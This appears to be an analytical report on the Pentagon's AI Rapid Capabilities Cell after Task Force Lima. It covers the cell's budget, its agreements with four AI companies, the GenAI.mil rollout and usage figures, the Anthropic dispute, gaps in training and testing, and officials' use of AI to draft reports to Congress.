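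Lugo wanted subject-matter experts (SMEs) in the loop, but he also saw a longer-term problem. The experts who could check the tools in 2024 had learned their subjects by doing the work themselves. If junior officers hand that work to a machine, he asked DefenseScoop, "are we going to still have SMEs in a generation or two from now?" He said his team considered such risks when it reviewed use cases, but he did not propose a way to keep training experts.

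## What did the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell take over, and what came of it?

The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell took over Task Force Lima's findings, some of its staff and the job of running pilots. A year after its launch, the cell led the development of GenAI.mil, a website that gives most of the department access to commercial generative AI. The department has published how many people use the site, but very little about what the cell's first $100 million produced.

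### The handover

CDAO managed the cell, and DIU helped carry out its work. Federal News Network reported that Plumb described three steps when she announced the cell on 11 December 2024. The cell would first test promising technology through quick experiments and prototypes, then assess whether the tools were useful and whether the department could scale them, and finally spread the successful ones through established purchasing routes. DefenseScoop reported that the cell would also work out what computing power and data the department needed for large-scale AI.

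Plumb said that some of the task force's leaders would join the cell and others would move to different CDAO projects. Lugo told GovCIO Media & Research that many of the leaders and staff would continue their work in the cell. Neither said how many people would join it. Lugo also said that the task force's knowledge would be "seamlessly transitioned". Jon Elliott, then the cell's deputy director, called the cell the "natural evolution" of the task force. He wanted to find out what happened when "hundreds to thousands of users" had constant access to generative AI.

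Closing the task force early also let Plumb and other Biden appointees launch the cell with a budget while they were still in office. Breaking Defense pointed out that the original deadline fell in early 2025, after they would have left.

The final report had proposed a "federation" of offices led by CDAO, so a new central unit did not necessarily conflict with that plan. The cell's announced work also covered only some of the federation's tasks and left out, for example, research on classification and security.

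### The first $100 million

The money came from the department's research and testing budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Plumb divided it into four parts:

| Amount | Purpose | Plan in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Generative AI from small and non-traditional companies | Choose from about 400 initial applications and make awards in mid-January 2025 |
| $35 million | Four pilots of frontier models, two for warfighting and two for office work | Start "immediately" and work in 90-day increments |
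| $20 million | Computing power and four sandboxes, one each with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Open two in January 2025 and two by the summer |
| $5 million | Experiments with users | Let military staff try tools and give feedback through GIDE |

Plumb would not say when the first tools would reach ordinary users, because that depended on how the tools performed. She pointed to the combatant commands' data-sharing system as a precedent; its first working version had taken nine to 12 months.

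The pilots started more slowly than she had suggested. About six months after the launch, SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production* reported that teams would start building prototypes that month and that the cell's leaders hoped to deliver them within the year. Elliott, by then the acting director, could not discuss the use cases in detail because of classification rules.

He said he hoped a logistics prototype would first show whether generative AI solved one unit's problem. If it did, the cell could recommend the technology for logistics elsewhere and use the experience to estimate how much computing power to buy, from whom and at what price. His team would also ask users whether a tool had improved their performance "or maybe decreased" it.

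Such comparisons would supply much of the evidence missing from the task force's executive summary. But the department does not appear to have published any, or to have said whether any pilot succeeded or failed. There is no clear public account of what the small companies built or whether all four sandboxes opened. Secrecy is a plausible reason for saying little about the warfighting pilots, but a weaker one for the two that dealt with office work. In June 2025, Elliott told a conference that chatbots on people's desks were producing "massive productivity gains", according to MeriTalk, which reported no supporting measurements.

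The department planned more work of the same kind. Its fiscal 2026 budget included a Frontier AI initiative for prototyping with generative AI companies and combatant commands, according to a summary by HigherGov, which tracks government contracts.

### Agreements with four AI companies

In June 2025, CDAO signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. A CDAO official told DefenseScoop that the company would "prototype agentic workflows to address our hardest challenges". In an agentic workflow, software responds to a single request by carrying out several actions by itself, such as searching for documents, extracting data and putting it in a spreadsheet. A month later, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

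A ceiling is the most the department may spend, and it can commit far less at first. CDAO initially set aside $1.9 million for OpenAI, less than 1% of the ceiling, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* (2025). The work was to run until July 2026.

It is unclear what part the cell played in these agreements. They closely resemble its work, which was to bring in frontier models and try them on military tasks. But CDAO did not mention the cell in the July announcement and said it had made the awards under its own purchasing authority, so the agreements can't be counted as a documented product of the cell, let alone of Task Force Lima.

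OpenAI later described its work on GenAI.mil as building on its earlier pilot with CDAO (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026).

### GenAI.mil

The department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government. CDAO said in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that the cell had driven the project and was part of the department's research and engineering office, which had absorbed CDAO that August.

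Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the under secretary who runs the research office, promised that 3 million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of the week. He said the department had "very little to show" for the previous five years in AI, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). That period included all of Task Force Lima's work.

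Elliott had described a similar plan to SIGNAL Media months earlier. The cell wanted to provide general tools "so that any user can then access a generative AI model" in daily work, and to learn from how people used them. GenAI.mil is the result most clearly traceable to Task Force Lima, because the task force's findings led to the cell, and the cell led the website's development. The department might have built such a site without the task force, though. CDAO's announcement attributed the launch to a mandate from President Trump and did not mention the task force.

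After two months, GenAI.mil had more than a million unique users, according to the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that five of the six military branches had by then declared it their main AI platform.

Officials' later figures are harder to compare. On 12 June 2026, Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). Later that month, CDAO (2026) put the number who had ever used GenAI.mil at just over 1.6 million. If both figures described the website, more than nine in ten people who had ever tried it were using it daily. That is hard to believe, so Michael may have been giving the total number of users. By September the site had more than 2 million users in a single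 week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). That is about two-thirds of the 3 million people it was built for.

The other models took longer to arrive. The department announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join the site, but it was not available there until 31 August. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes months of security testing before the launch. xAI's Grok also arrived on 31 August. The department approved both models at Impact Level 5, a security grade for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

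Anthropic's Claude did not join them. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Anthropic insisted on contract terms against using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. It then designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in late August a federal judge ruled the designation "illegal and baseless". The dispute showed that a department that buys its models can lose one over a disagreement with the supplier. Having several suppliers makes such a loss less damaging, and an official told Vincent that the department wanted to avoid depending on any one of them.

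In 2026, CDAO also set up a GenAI.mil Task Force to help military units use the site. The task force has worked on streamlining tasks for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. Task Force Lima had to find out whether and where generative AI was suitable, while the new task force is supposed to make it part of how the Pentagon works.

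### Does the cell still exist?

The cell was still active in March 2026, when GovCon Wire's *How DOW’s AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (2026) named Elliott as its director. Its status since CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 is not public. According to the renaming announcement, published by Newsroom America, existing programs would continue "uninterrupted", but the announcement did not mention the cell. The cell originally worked on experimental prototypes, and Cameron Stanley, the head of the office, said in the announcement that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes".

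Eleven days later, Vincent found only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, on the office's leadership page, which had previously listed more people. Pentagon spokespeople did not give her an updated account of how the office was organized. The cell may still be working under its old name, or the office may have merged it into the teams that run GenAI.mil.

### Four recommendations and what followed

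Task Force Lima had recommended giving staff safer chatbots by expanding the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT. GenAI.mil serves the same purpose on a much larger scale, using commercial products. CDAO did not say in the launch announcement whether GenAI.mil would replace the two older chatbots, but the services had less reason to expand them after adopting a common site. By July 2025, CDAO had also been offering the combatant commands and the Joint Staff a choice of models through an Army service powered by Ask Sage, the tool whose designer had criticized the Space Force's pause. In June 2026, CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, an older search tool, to GenAI.mil.

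The department followed the advice on frontier models in substance, but the decision is harder to trace to the task force. CDAO had asked for licenses to run these models on the department's own systems, and GenAI.mil gives staff access to them in secured cloud environments. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the department "must leverage – not compete with – commercial innovation", noting that the leading AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025 alone. Lugo had reached the same conclusion two years earlier from the cost of a single model. But Stanley attributed the department's strategy to seven years of lessons from Project Maven, an earlier military AI program, "and subsequent AI efforts". Those efforts could include Task Force Lima, or the price of frontier models could have led both men to the same view independently.

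The computing shortage that the task force reported has also persisted. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them, about 1,500 times what the cell had for computing and sandboxes. Michael said commercial data centers alone could not meet the need, because secret work requires a cloud cut off from other systems.

Training has grown much more slowly than use. CDAO offered all employees free GenAI.mil training from the start, in line with the recommendation to teach more of the force about AI. Michael said that by June 2026, 50,000 people had signed up and others were on a waiting list. That is one sign-up for every 30 users. Some users may have learned elsewhere, but the waiting list suggests that the department could not meet demand.

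Michael was not very worried about untrained users. He said there were clear policies and the same rules applied as for a web browser: "It's not that different." The comparison is reasonable for forbidden searches or careless handling of data. It works less well for mistakes, because a chatbot writes a new answer instead of showing pages that other people wrote, and that answer may contain an error found in none of its sources.

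The cell's testing methods resembled the task force's advice to put testers inside each pilot team. Elliott planned to test prototypes repeatedly throughout their life instead of running one large test at the end, so that each result could guide the next round of work. Plumb had defended careful testing by saying "better brakes make faster trains". She said each use case would need its own standard of reliability, much as Lugo had proposed.

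The department has published few results, however. In one set of trials, testers tried to provoke errors and biased answers from language models used in health care, and found more than 800 potential issues. Biometric Update reported the trials alongside the cell's work but didn't say that the cell ran them. For GenAI.mil, CDAO said that Gemini consults retrieved documents and Google Search before answering and that this "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations, but it gave no error rate. The site's Impact Level 5 certification covers the protection of data, not the accuracy of answers.

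### Reports to Congress

At the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Michael gave an example in June 2026 of how people were using GenAI.mil. He said someone who has to send Congress an annual report can "load all the papers onto it" and have it draft in five hours a report that would otherwise take staff 200 hours. Eight days later, Hale (2026) reported the practice to a wider audience in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

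According to DefenseScoop's account of the speech, Michael gave this as one example of the uses that had spread through the department. He was imitating an enthusiastic employee and did not name a particular report, so the figures may be rough. He spoke of a draft, which people could still revise, but he did not say whether the five hours included checking or who did the checking.

This matters because, under the task force's interim guidance, whoever uses the tool remains the author. If the five hours include everything, the staff have one-fortieth of the usual time to produce and check the report. At Blair Johnson's estimated rate for summaries, they could check about 100 pages in that time if they did nothing else. If the five hours cover only the draft, the saving is smaller than Michael suggested, but it could still be large, since gathering and arranging the material probably takes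 up much of the 200 hours.

Michael distinguished this kind of office work from combat. He said people still drew up target lists "independent of AI", while AI could help choose the best time for a strike by considering the weather and the position of friendly forces. An error in a report to Congress is less immediately dangerous than one in a strike plan, but it may go unnoticed for longer. Lawmakers use such reports to decide what to fund and what to investigate. If a draft leaves out a failed test and the official who signs the report does not notice, lawmakers may never learn of the failure.
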